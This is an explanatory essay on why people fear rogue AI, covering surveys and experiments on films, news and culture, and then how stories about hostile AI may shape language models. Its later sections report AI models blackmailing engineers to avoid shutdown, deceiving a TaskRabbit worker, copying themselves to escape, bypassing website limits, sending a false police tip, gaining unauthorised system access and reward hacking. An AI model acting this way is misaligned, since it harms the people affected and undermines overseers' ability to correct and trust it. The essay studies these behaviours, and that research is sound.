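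The studies suggest that people's fear of losing control to machines is a response to the machines themselves rather than a displaced fear about their own lives. People became more suspicious or felt more threatened when they learned that a system worked without instructions, could ignore commands or served somebody else's interests, whereas their sense of control over their own lives made little difference. A displaced fear should depend mostly on how helpless people feel and only a little on what the machine is like.

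These features also make Omohundro's chess robot and Russell's coffee robot dangerous. So the fear of losing control describes what could go wrong fairly accurately, even if an experiment with an imaginary shopping app is no evidence of how likely it is. The fear is less accurate when people also imagine the machine secretly plotting, because the expert arguments don't depend on a plot.

The evidence does not favour Winner over Chiang. People worry about what a machine does by itself and about whom it works for, and both are real problems that can occur together or separately. A shopping assistant that quietly favours the company running it is not rogue from the company's point of view, but its customers have reason to distrust it. Solving one problem can also make the other worse. An AI that always obeyed its owner and let the owner switch it off would remove Russell's worry, but it would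 give a company or government of the kind Chiang fears an extremely capable system that carried out every order.

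## How stories and national cultures shape the fear

People worry about machines that act by themselves or serve somebody else, but few have encountered a machine that ignores its instructions. Much of what they know about such machines comes from films and the news. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of a list of AI films that included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

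The defence analyst Paul Scharre, quoted in an article by ICDS (2018), an Estonian think tank, noticed how often the Terminator films came up in debates about autonomous weapons. Without such films, Scharre asked, "would we fear autonomous lethal machines?" If fiction causes the fear, people who watch more of it should be more afraid, and showing it to people in an experiment should frighten them. If fiction only gives people images for a fear they already have, it should change what they picture more than how much they worry.

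### Science fiction fans and killer robots

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a version of Scharre's question. They explain on the website Good Authority that participants said which Hollywood films and series on a list they had seen, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, so the films were fresh in their minds. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference.

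Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more opposed still if they had just answered questions about films, but this was true only of the keenest fans. When participants explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. In a separate article, Carpenter reports that support for a ban did not depend on whether the question named the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or described it neutrally. She concludes that campaigners are "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

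Reminding the fans of what they had watched strengthened their opposition to autonomous weapons, which suggests that films can influence attitudes. But someone can oppose these weapons without expecting them to rebel, for example because nobody would be accountable if a machine shot the wrong person.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a nationally representative panel of Americans in 2020 and later questioned many of them again. When asked for their thoughts about AI in general, 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, often films with menacing machines. Another 13 per cent described AI as a danger, though this group included people who feared for their jobs or privacy as well as those who expected AI to take over the world.

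People who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention it, but no more likely to describe AI as a danger. They supported AI about as much as other people and did not turn against it between the two surveys. Brewer and colleagues did find that science fiction fans who often talked about technology became less favourable to AI, while those who closely followed technology news became more favourable. But these combinations explained less than one extra percentage point of the differences between people's attitudes.

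### Nine bad robots and eight good ones

A question about AI in general may miss an effect on one particular fear. In *Great Expectations?*, Horstmann and Krämer (2019) measured separately whether people expected robots to rebel. They asked 433 people with a European background, mostly women, with an average age of 29, which of 25 film and television robots they remembered. From participants' ratings, they identified nine robots seen as bad, including HAL 9000 and the Terminator, and eight seen as good, including R2-D2 and Wall-E. Participants also said how much they agreed with statements such as "Robots will try to free themselves from humans."

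For each bad robot that people remembered, their expectation that robots would become a threat was about 0.08 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone who remembered all nine would therefore score about 0.7 points higher than someone who remembered none. Remembering good robots made no reliable difference. All the measured kinds of experience with robots, real and fictional, together explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in this expectation.

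Horstmann and Krämer also asked about general anxiety, with statements such as "I don't know why, but humanoid robots scare me." People who remembered more bad robots from films were more likely to expect robots to rebel as they do in the films, but they were not significantly more anxious. Anxiety was most strongly related to whether people liked technology. This suggests that films do not simply make people afraid of robots.

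The study cannot show whether the films or the fear came first. People who already expect a robot revolt may enjoy films about one, or remember the villains better. Everyone also answered the questions in the same order, so thinking about film robots may have affected what they said about real ones.

### Showing people a film

An experiment can avoid the problem that people choose what they watch. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two little-known 2012 films. One, *Robot and Frank*, is about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia who befriends the robot that looks after him. The other, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, has no robots and is about a man who says he has built a time machine.

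The students who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what a service robot for the elderly would do. They scored one point higher on this on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use such a robot, immediately (0.16 points) or after two weeks (0.12). The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, and because the robot in the film was friendly, the study does not show how a film with a hostile robot, such as *The Terminator*, would have affected the students.

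In an experiment described by Brewer and colleagues, support for AI was lowest among people who saw a menacing fictional machine, such as Skynet, with a text presenting AI as a danger, and highest among those who saw a helpful robot with a text about progress. This is evidence that fictional images can affect opinion, at least when paired with a matching argument. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments, unrelated to AI, in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. Fiction can therefore change attitudes, though not always the ones critics expect.

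### Futures that people can picture

Interviews show more directly how people use films when they think about AI. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students at universities in Budapest, none of them studying a technical subject. They interviewed half in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and half in 2024 and 2025. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

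The students easily imagined bad futures. Many thought first of *The Terminator*, and one answered simply, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures tended to be short and vague, or close to the present, with better healthcare or robots that washed the dishes. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight referred to it anyway. Even people who avoided the genre knew the plots from internet jokes and conversation, and one man said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

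Most of the students either did not expect these bad futures to happen or thought they were 100 to 200 years away. They thought the films exaggerated something partly true, and only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic. In the later interviews they relied less on films and more on their own experience with tools such as ChatGPT, and they talked more about lost jobs and false information. A chatbot's fluency made the films seem more believable to a few students, while others thought it showed how exaggerated the films were.

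Sixty students don't represent the public, and someone who has just spent several minutes describing a robot war may want to sound sensible when asked what will really happen. Still, the interviews fit the survey results well. The students got their images from fiction but decided for themselves how seriously to take them. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a warning about a real danger because it sounds like a film plot they know.

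### Five headlines about catastrophe

News reports may persuade people more than films do, since readers expect them to be true. Critics often say that talk of AI causing extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

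They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines about AI in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the results. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about present harms such as bias, and a third about benefits. A fourth group read none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be.

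| Effect of reading about catastrophe | First experiment to measure it | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI could cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Belief that AI could cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested so many hypotheses that some would seem to succeed by chance, so they also corrected for multiple testing. Both effects on belief in catastrophe remained significant. The only sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in the impact of present harms, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in June. Throughout, participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes.

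Headlines can make people more afraid of an AI catastrophe, but reading five of them raised the rating by only about a quarter of a point. Years of films and news might have a larger effect than a few minutes of reading, and might have had it before the experiment began, leaving the headlines little to add. Participants gave their ratings right after reading, so the study does not show whether the difference lasted.

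Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people to find ones that would move the public to act. They report that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They think warnings of extinction work less well partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot see themselves in the story. This suggests that decades of robot films have not left the public ready to panic at the mention of extinction.

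### Thirty years of the New York Times

A one-time survey cannot show when the fear grew. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched the more than three million articles the New York Times published between January 1986 and mid-2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They found over 8,000 and paid online workers to label the hopes and fears in each, with three workers per paragraph.

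The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of the technology more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years counted. Yet optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in the fear of losing control in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015.

The timing suggests that films did not drive the change. The newspaper's association of AI with science fiction peaked in the early 1990s, but its coverage of AI rose sharply from late 2009, after a front-page story about a meeting of researchers at Asilomar in California. By then, newspapers were reporting some researchers' own worries. One article from 2009 described computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control.

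Fast and Horvitz found the fear of losing control only 231 times in thirty years, so the early percentages rest on very few articles. They accepted a label even if only one of the three workers chose it, and when they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. They also explained loss of control to the workers using Skynet and *Ex Machina* as examples, which may have led the workers to notice the fear mainly where it resembled a film.

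### From *Scary Robots* to the polls of 2026

In a British survey that Cave and colleagues published in 2019, 85 per cent of respondents said they had heard of AI. Asked to describe it to a friend, a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Another 36 gave only a short expression of anxiety, such as "scary" or "creepy".

Thirty per cent thought it likely that computers would become more powerful than people, and 16 per cent thought it unlikely. About a fifth expected this to affect them in their own lifetime. Nearly 62 per cent disagreed that they could influence how AI developed. Some thought they were too old or knew too little, while others said companies would go ahead whatever the public wanted. Hardly any of these respondents drew on films to describe the loss of control that Winner and Chiang wrote about.

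More recent polls show much wider concern, at least in the United States. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to a comparison of polls by Our World in Data. In an AP-NORC poll published the following month, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly.

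The British and American figures do not show whether the fear has grown, because the pollsters asked different questions in different countries. Cave and colleagues also gave people a ten-point scale from concern to excitement and counted only the three lowest scores as concern, while the Quinnipiac figure includes everyone who was "somewhat" concerned. If the fear has grown, films are an unlikely reason, because *The Terminator* was already 35 years old in 2019. Since then, the number of people using AI has grown to more than a billion.

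### Astro Boy and the Japanese exception

Critics often say that the fear of rogue machines is Western, and cite Japan as a culture without it. Part of the usual explanation is animism, the belief that things other than people and animals can have spirits. In Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, a spirit may live in a tree, a rock or a tool, so a machine could have one too. In Christian and Jewish tradition only God gives life, so a person who makes a living thing oversteps human limits. Berent's theory that people find thinking matter disturbing would also imply less fear among animists, if they are less inclined to separate mind from matter.

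Astro Boy is the hero of a comic that Osamu Tezuka began in 1952. A scientist builds him to replace his dead son, then sells him to a circus when the robot fails to grow. Astro Boy still uses his strength to protect people, whereas Frankenstein's creature takes revenge after similar treatment. Horstmann and Krämer cite the robot researcher Bartneck, who observed that evil robots are more popular in Western fiction than in Japan, where robots may be good and fight evil humans or other robots. Japanese stories therefore have dangerous robots too.

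The difference was hard to find when researchers compared people instead of stories. In 2006 Bartneck and colleagues published a survey of 467 people in seven countries. They recruited about half at universities and half through online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The Japanese participants were less positive about robots than the stereotype suggests. The Americans were the most positive, and the Mexicans the most negative.

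Three years later, *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?*, by Karl MacDorman and two colleagues, compared the academic staff of a Japanese and an American university. The Japanese staff had much more experience of robots. But on a test of how quickly people pair things together, which is meant to reveal associations they may not admit to, both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots, and both linked weapons more strongly with robots than with humans. The researchers concluded that Japan's many robots probably had more to do with its history, economy and government policy than with a special fondness for them.

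University staff and fans of a robot dog do not represent their national populations, so these studies do not rule out a difference between cultures. Cultures may also differ on one kind of threat and not another. *Public vs Media Opinion on Robots* (2019) cites research in which people in Western cultures thought robots would challenge what makes humans special, while the Japanese public did not. If that is right, robots pose less of an identity threat in Japan, which fits the argument from animism. The finding does not show whether Japanese people expect a powerful machine to obey them.

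### Americans and Chinese on the same shopping app

Zhao and colleagues found that people suspect AI that works by itself or for a company. They ran their last experiment, about a shopping app, in both the United States and China. The researchers expected autonomy to worry Americans more than Chinese participants, because they described it partly in terms of privacy. Americans believed more of the conspiracy theories about AI overall, but country accounted for only about 2.5 per cent of the variation in belief, compared with 5 per cent for the app's autonomy and 6 per cent for whose interests it served.

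Autonomy also raised suspicion in both countries, with no significant difference between them. Whether the app served its users or the company mattered much more to Chinese participants than to Americans, explaining about 14 per cent of the variation among Chinese participants and about 1 per cent among Americans. This is the opposite of what one would expect if Chinese people simply trusted AI.

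Zhao and colleagues attributed part of the gap between the countries to the Chinese participants' lower concern about privacy. The Chinese participants were also younger, with an average age of 32 against 39, and about 92 per cent had a university degree, compared with 57 per cent of the Americans. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but apparently not for education. People in China may also be more careful about agreeing that those in power use technology against them, and it is hard to tell from a questionnaire whether someone who disagrees is cautious or trusting.

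Polls of whole populations do find a gap. In a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Religion and comics don't easily explain this pattern, because Latin America is mostly Christian. Neither does a fixed national character, because Bartneck's Mexican participants were the most negative in 2006. The two surveys asked about different things, but if attitudes in a region can change within twenty years, its oldest beliefs are unlikely to be the main cause.

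General confidence in science is one alternative explanation. In *Conditional Values* (2026), an analysis of attitudes to AI across countries, the belief that science and technology do good was the most consistent predictor of a favourable view of AI, although the link was weaker in some places. This leaves open why confidence in technology differs between countries. Economic growth could be part of the answer, since people who have seen wages rise as new technology arrived have reason to expect the same again. Trust in government could also matter, because people who think officials will control a dangerous product have less reason to fear it.

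These explanations lead to different predictions about Japan. Its economy has grown slowly for decades and its population is old, so if growth and youth account for the enthusiasm elsewhere in Asia, Japanese people should feel about AI much as Europeans do. If animism accounts for it, they should be among the people most relaxed about AI in the world, whatever their age or income. A useful survey would compare Japanese and European people of the same age and ask separately whether they are excited about AI products, whether they trust their government to regulate them, and whether they think a very capable machine would let people switch it off. Answers to the first question, the kind international polls usually ask, reveal little about the fear of rogue machines.

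## What AI systems learn from stories about hostile AI

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, a stage that developers call pretraining. The collection includes science fiction, plot summaries of *The Terminator* and technical papers on how an AI might deceive its makers.

To predict a story well, a model has to predict what the story's characters will do. After pretraining, developers train the model further to answer as a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, thinks of the assistant as one of the characters that a model learns to simulate in pretraining and that post-training then refines. The company leaves open whether post-training also gives a model goals of its own, and whether this view will still hold as developers do more post-training.

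If writing about AI mostly shows machines that lie and avoid being switched off, a model playing the part of an AI may do the same. Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, raised this possibility in a 2025 post as TurnTrout, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. A misaligned system acts against what its developers and users intend. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner says the effect is still "pretty hypothetical".

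### Four models with different reading

To test the idea properly, researchers have to train the same model several times and change only what it learns about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with four small models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model got ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most of the writing about AI, using a list of blocked terms that caught 9.3 per cent of the main collection. The other two got ordinary web text plus about 1 per cent of extra documents written by other AI models. For one model, these documents showed AIs misbehaving in difficult situations, and for the other, they showed AIs behaving well.

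The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own goals. The misaligned answer always offered something useful for many different goals, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. About two thirds of the questions described situations that also appeared in the extra documents. The rest tested whether the lesson carried over to other situations.

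| Training text | Misaligned answers, situations in the extra documents | Misaligned answers, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most writing about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing writing about AI from the training data improved the model's answers, which suggests that ordinary discussion of AI does some harm. But adding documents about misbehaving AI raised the share of misaligned answers by only six percentage points, and did not raise it at all in new situations. Even the worst model gave misaligned answers only about half the time, the rate expected from random guessing.

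Good examples of AI behavior had a much larger effect than bad ones, and a larger effect than leaving out writing about AI. Many of the good examples showed an AI considering a harmful action and explaining why it chose otherwise. The model trained without writing about AI had seen hardly any such dilemmas, so it had little to draw on when the researchers put it in one.

The effect of good examples persisted after post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples gave misaligned answers 9 per cent of the time and the model with ordinary text 34 per cent. The model with extra bad examples did better than the one with ordinary text, though worse than the one with good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to remove in later training if a model has learned to recognise it. If so, training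 on more stories about hostile AI would not necessarily make a model more hostile.

The experiment cannot show how much of the effect comes from fiction, because the blocked terms removed ordinary discussion of AI along with HAL 9000, and the extra documents included research papers and news articles as well as film plots. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each model, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. They also acknowledge that choosing between two written answers is much simpler than acting in the world.

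Their results bear on whether people who warn about AI should keep quiet in case their warnings teach it to misbehave. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that one more story makes a negligible difference, and that companies can filter their training data if the effect proves serious. The group has an interest in this answer, since the question about the disloyal successor came from *AI 2027*, but the results support it. The extra documents about misbehaving AI, which together were as long as tens of thousands of novels, moved the answers by six points at most.

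### Blackmail in a made-up company

The best-known misbehaviour that developers have blamed on fiction appeared in a test that Anthropic published in 2025. Researchers put models from several companies into invented dilemmas, and some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's public version of *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time.

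In the technical version of *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the blackmail to a gap in Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not cover situations in which Claude could act by itself, for instance by sending messages. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs in such stories during pretraining, "most likely" through science fiction. Anthropic was less guarded on social media, where it blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*).

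Two of their findings fit this explanation. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This would make sense if safety training had improved the character called Claude but not the model's other AI characters. The researchers also trained a model on invented stories in which an AI behaves well, and it misbehaved significantly less even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger set that combined such stories with documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

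If training on stories about well-behaved AI makes a model less likely to blackmail, that is better evidence that such stories help than that stories about hostile AI caused the problem. They might also improve a model that had learned to blackmail from accounts of human blackmailers. Other training worked too. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar tests, the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the answers also explained the values behind the refusal, it fell to 3 per cent. Conversations in which Claude advised a person with an ethical problem did equally well with far less text, although the AI in them faced no dilemma of its own.

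Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. But Kutasov and colleagues disclose that they trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations much like those in the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. Anthropic says its checks cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

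According to a commentary in The Next Web (2026), Claude "did what the stories said it would do". On this reading, Claude continued a familiar plot, and its behavior can be explained without supposing that it wanted to survive.

### The TaskRabbit worker and the copied chatbot

People also turn the tests into stories and leave things out. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told a television audience that OpenAI's GPT-4 had failed to solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. In his account, GPT-4 then went to TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve the puzzle. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it said it had impaired vision, and the worker believed it.

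Quanta Magazine reviewed the transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, and called this version "wildly misleading". The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human, said that it already had a TaskRabbit account, and given it a credit card and a false name, Mary Brown. They dealt with the worker on its behalf and prompted the model when it lost track of the task. Quanta later corrected its own account of how much the researchers had guided the model. The misleading version began before Harari, with OpenAI's published description of the test, which left out the prompts. Quanta suspects that frightening stories are good advertising, though it offers no direct evidence that OpenAI omitted the prompts for that reason.

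The researchers' prompts supplied the false name, Mary Brown, but by Quanta's account GPT-4 produced the excuse about its eyesight. Quanta explains that this was a likely thing for Mary Brown to say because the internet is full of complaints about captchas from people with poor sight. That explanation is probably right, but the worker was still deceived.

Quanta found a similar omission in Hinton's story about the chatbot that copied itself to another server. In the transcripts, which came from the testing group Apollo Research, the model was instructed to promote renewable energy, told that "nothing else matters", and told to reach its goal "at all cost". It then received a company email saying that it was being shut down because the company no longer cared about renewable energy, and explaining how it might copy itself. Hinton told Quanta that he had based his remarks on a passage in Anthropic's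 description of Claude 4, so he may have had another test in mind.

The missing prompts are a good reason to doubt that the chatbot wanted to live. They do much less to weaken Hinton's other argument, that a capable agent will protect itself as a means to whatever goal people give it, because the instructions mentioned renewable energy and not survival. But when researchers tell a model to succeed at all costs and then show it how to escape, they learn that it can act on those cues but little about what it would do with an ordinary task.

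### Workarounds that nobody asked for

Quanta's essay concluded that there was no reason to fear AI tricking people to avoid shutdown, unless people told it to. In October 2026 Anthropic reported cases in which Claude, during tests and internal use, had got around restrictions on real websites without being told to, while doing ordinary tasks such as looking up data and filling in forms. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning that Claude found a way round an obstacle when it should have stopped.

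In one case a university's online tool returned an error, and Claude used a weakness in the server to finish the calculation. In other cases it reached public data without paying the fee, or submitted a real government form after losing the practice copy. Mitchell's friend who goes for coffee might try another café if the first one is shut, but Claude's behaviour at the university was more like climbing in through an open window and using the machine.

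One case was closer to the TaskRabbit story. During a test, Claude had to carry out example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, written as if by someone who remembered a person near the scene. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was making up sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. Like the excuse about poor eyesight, the tip was text the model made up to fit the situation. The police system marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators.

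The tests were partly to blame. According to a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026), Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some failures by stating clearly which sites and actions were allowed, but adds that people give AI systems vague tasks every day. The company called the real-world impact minimal and cut off live internet access in all its internal tests until it had checked its safeguards. Anthropic published examples, so its report does not show how often Claude behaves like this.

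Journalists also retold these cases more dramatically. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, suggests burglary, but in the main government examples Claude was seeking data already available to the public, some of it for a fee. The Business Times wrote of a "rogue AI" in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The phrase is fair if it implies no malice, but many readers will picture Skynet.

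These cases more likely stem from reward hacking than from science fiction. In reward hacking, a system in training learns to collect its reward through a loophole without doing the task properly. Nothing the systems did, including avoiding fees for public records, looks borrowed from fiction. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) also connects the cases to reward hacking, and reports Anthropic's warning that a model's own explanations are not a reliable guide to its motives.

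The Japanese site ITmedia (2026) reported that Anthropic had already tested what reward hacking can do. It deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training exercises in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model then tried to escape from its testing environment, attack other systems and rewrite its own reward. It had not behaved this badly before the training. This is better evidence of a cause than the blackmail research offers, because Anthropic added the suspected cause and the behaviour followed. Anthropic does not regard reward hacking as the only source of misalignment.

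More serious incidents earlier in 2026 also began with a task. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a cybersecurity test connected to the internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. ITmedia adds that Claude had been told it had no internet access, and that in some cases a real website had the same name as an invented target. Anthropic found that Claude tended to dismiss signs that the systems were real, and was willing to do harm "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

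### Acting the villain

A behaviour learned from stories can still be harmful. If a model threatens an engineer because AIs in fiction do so, he has the same reasons to be afraid as if the model hated him. Similarly, an actor who pours real poison while playing a poisoner can kill another actor without disliking him. Mitchell's warning about AI systems with access to a bank account is based on the same point.

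The source of bad behavior does affect when to expect it. A model that copies fictional villains should behave worst in dramatic situations, such as when it learns that someone is about to replace it. A model that has learned to finish tasks by any available route could cause trouble whenever a tool breaks, which is likely to happen much more often. The October cases were of this second kind.

Stories about hostile AI also affect what tests can show. When a model resists shutdown in a test, it may have worked out that staying on would help with its task, as Omohundro's argument predicts, or it may have learned the behaviour from fiction or from Omohundro's own writing. Tice and colleagues' model, trained without most writing about AI, offers a partial check, since it still gave the self-serving answer 22 to 31 per cent of the time. But it may have been guessing on some questions, and it could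 have learned self-protection from ordinary writing about people. A better check would give such a model real tasks, which these small models could not carry out.

Better stories may not help much if a system later learns to cheat. Tice and colleagues found that their good examples did not stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after further training on a narrow set of bad examples. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a more direct attempt with a larger model, Llama 3.3, and about 56,000 invented documents. The documents presented cheating on training exercises, known as reward hacking, as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find faults in the exercises. They were meant to let a model learn to cheat without starting to behave badly in other ways, but they did not prevent the wider bad behaviour.

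## Whether the origin of a fear counts against it

Many critics of AI risk argue that the fear of rogue machines is mistaken because of where it comes from. They say, for example, that people picked it up from films, or that people expect a clever machine to want power because clever people often do. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, which tries to show that a belief is unjustified because what caused it has no connection with its truth. Such arguments sometimes work, but they prove less than these critics tend to claim, even if the critics are right about the origin of the fear.

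### Causes and reasons

Applied to AI, the argument has three steps:

1. People fear rogue machines because of X, which might be films, guilt or an evolved fear of strangers.
2. X would make people afraid whether or not the machines were dangerous.
3. Their fear is therefore no evidence that the machines are dangerous.

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, calls the claim that a certain process explains a belief the causal premise, and the claim that the process would operate whether or not the belief were true the epistemic premise. Both premises hold when someone decides what to believe by flipping a coin, because the coin explains the belief but has nothing to do with the facts. Anyone who learns that they formed a belief this way should give it up. Philosophers still disagree about the exact principle behind this conclusion. *The epistemology of evolutionary debunking*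 (2021) reports serious challenges to the principles behind the best-known debunking arguments, which concern morality.

A debunking argument is easy to confuse with the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim just because of where it came from. Kahane gives the example of a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the suggestion is right, it casts no doubt on the views. A critic would still have to find flaws in the reasons Marx gave.

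In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis coined the name Bulverism for a common form of the fallacy. He imagined a five-year-old, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that nobody needs to refute an opponent whose error they can explain. Lewis answered with the example of a man who has done his accounts and thinks he has a large bank balance. The only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to check the sums. If they are wrong, it then makes sense to ask what led him astray.

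The accountant differs from the coin-flipper because other people can check his work. A person who shivers at a talking robot but can give no reason for the fear is more like the coin-flipper. Bostrom's argument that most goals give a machine a reason to stay switched on is more like the accountant's work, so a critic has to check its steps.

Kahane also sets a high standard for the causal premise, under which the suspect cause has to explain the belief so completely that good reasons played no part. Perhaps Einstein would never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't weaken the theory of relativity. Suppose *The Terminator* terrified a girl of twelve, and as an adult she read Bostrom and found him convincing. The film may explain why she read the book without explaining why she agreed with it.

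A critic can reply that fear also led the person to accept the argument. Kahane calls this rationalisation, in which a person looks for reasons to keep a belief and the search is biased. Yudkowsky accused an imaginary magazine artist of this when the artist worked out why aliens would desire human women. But this is a criticism of the person's reasoning. A frightened reader may accept a sound argument for bad reasons, and a calm reader can still check the argument.

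### A fear as a piece of evidence

Simple arithmetic shows how much a successful debunking argument achieves. Suppose the danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real, an arbitrary figure for someone who has not yet considered how people feel about it. Then, of 1,000 worlds that look the same so far, machines are dangerous in 100 and harmless in 900.

If people are 90 per cent likely to be afraid whether or not the danger is real, they are afraid in 90 of the 100 dangerous worlds and 810 of the 900 harmless ones. Of those 900 worlds where people are afraid, 90 are dangerous, which is still 10 per cent. If people are 90 per cent likely to be afraid when the danger is real and 60 per cent likely when it is not, they are afraid in 90 dangerous worlds and 540 harmless ones. Of those 630 worlds, 90 are dangerous, or about 14 per cent.

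| Chance that people are afraid: danger real / not real | Chance of danger if people are afraid | Chance of danger if people are calm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% / 60% | 14% | 3% |
| 60% / 90% | 7% | 31% |

Someone who raised their estimate from 10 to 14 per cent because so many people were afraid, and then learned that people would have been just as afraid if the machines were harmless, should go back to 10 per cent. The argument gives them no reason to go lower, because debunking removes a reason for belief without giving one for disbelief. Kahane calls debunking arguments "purely negative". The fear would count against the danger only if people were more afraid of harmless machines than of dangerous ones, as in the last row, and none of the usual explanations implies that.

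The table is based on Bayes's theorem, which gives how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky told the science writer Horgan that the theorem is like a law of thermodynamics for thinking. A person cannot justifiably be 99 per cent sure of something without good starting assumptions, strong evidence or some of both. This applies to anyone who is certain of either doom or safety.

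The cause of the fear of AI determines which row of the table describes it. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety*, by a psychologist, attributes the fear to "a form of cognitive bias owed to our evolved psychology". Before there were courts and police, strangers were often dangerous, so natural selection favoured people who were wary of the smallest sign of them. The tracks of twenty strangers were more alarming than the tracks of one. The article argues that people extend this wariness to any unfamiliar mind, which is why, in stories, aliens cross the galaxy to steal or molest and ordinary people become vengeful ghosts when they die.

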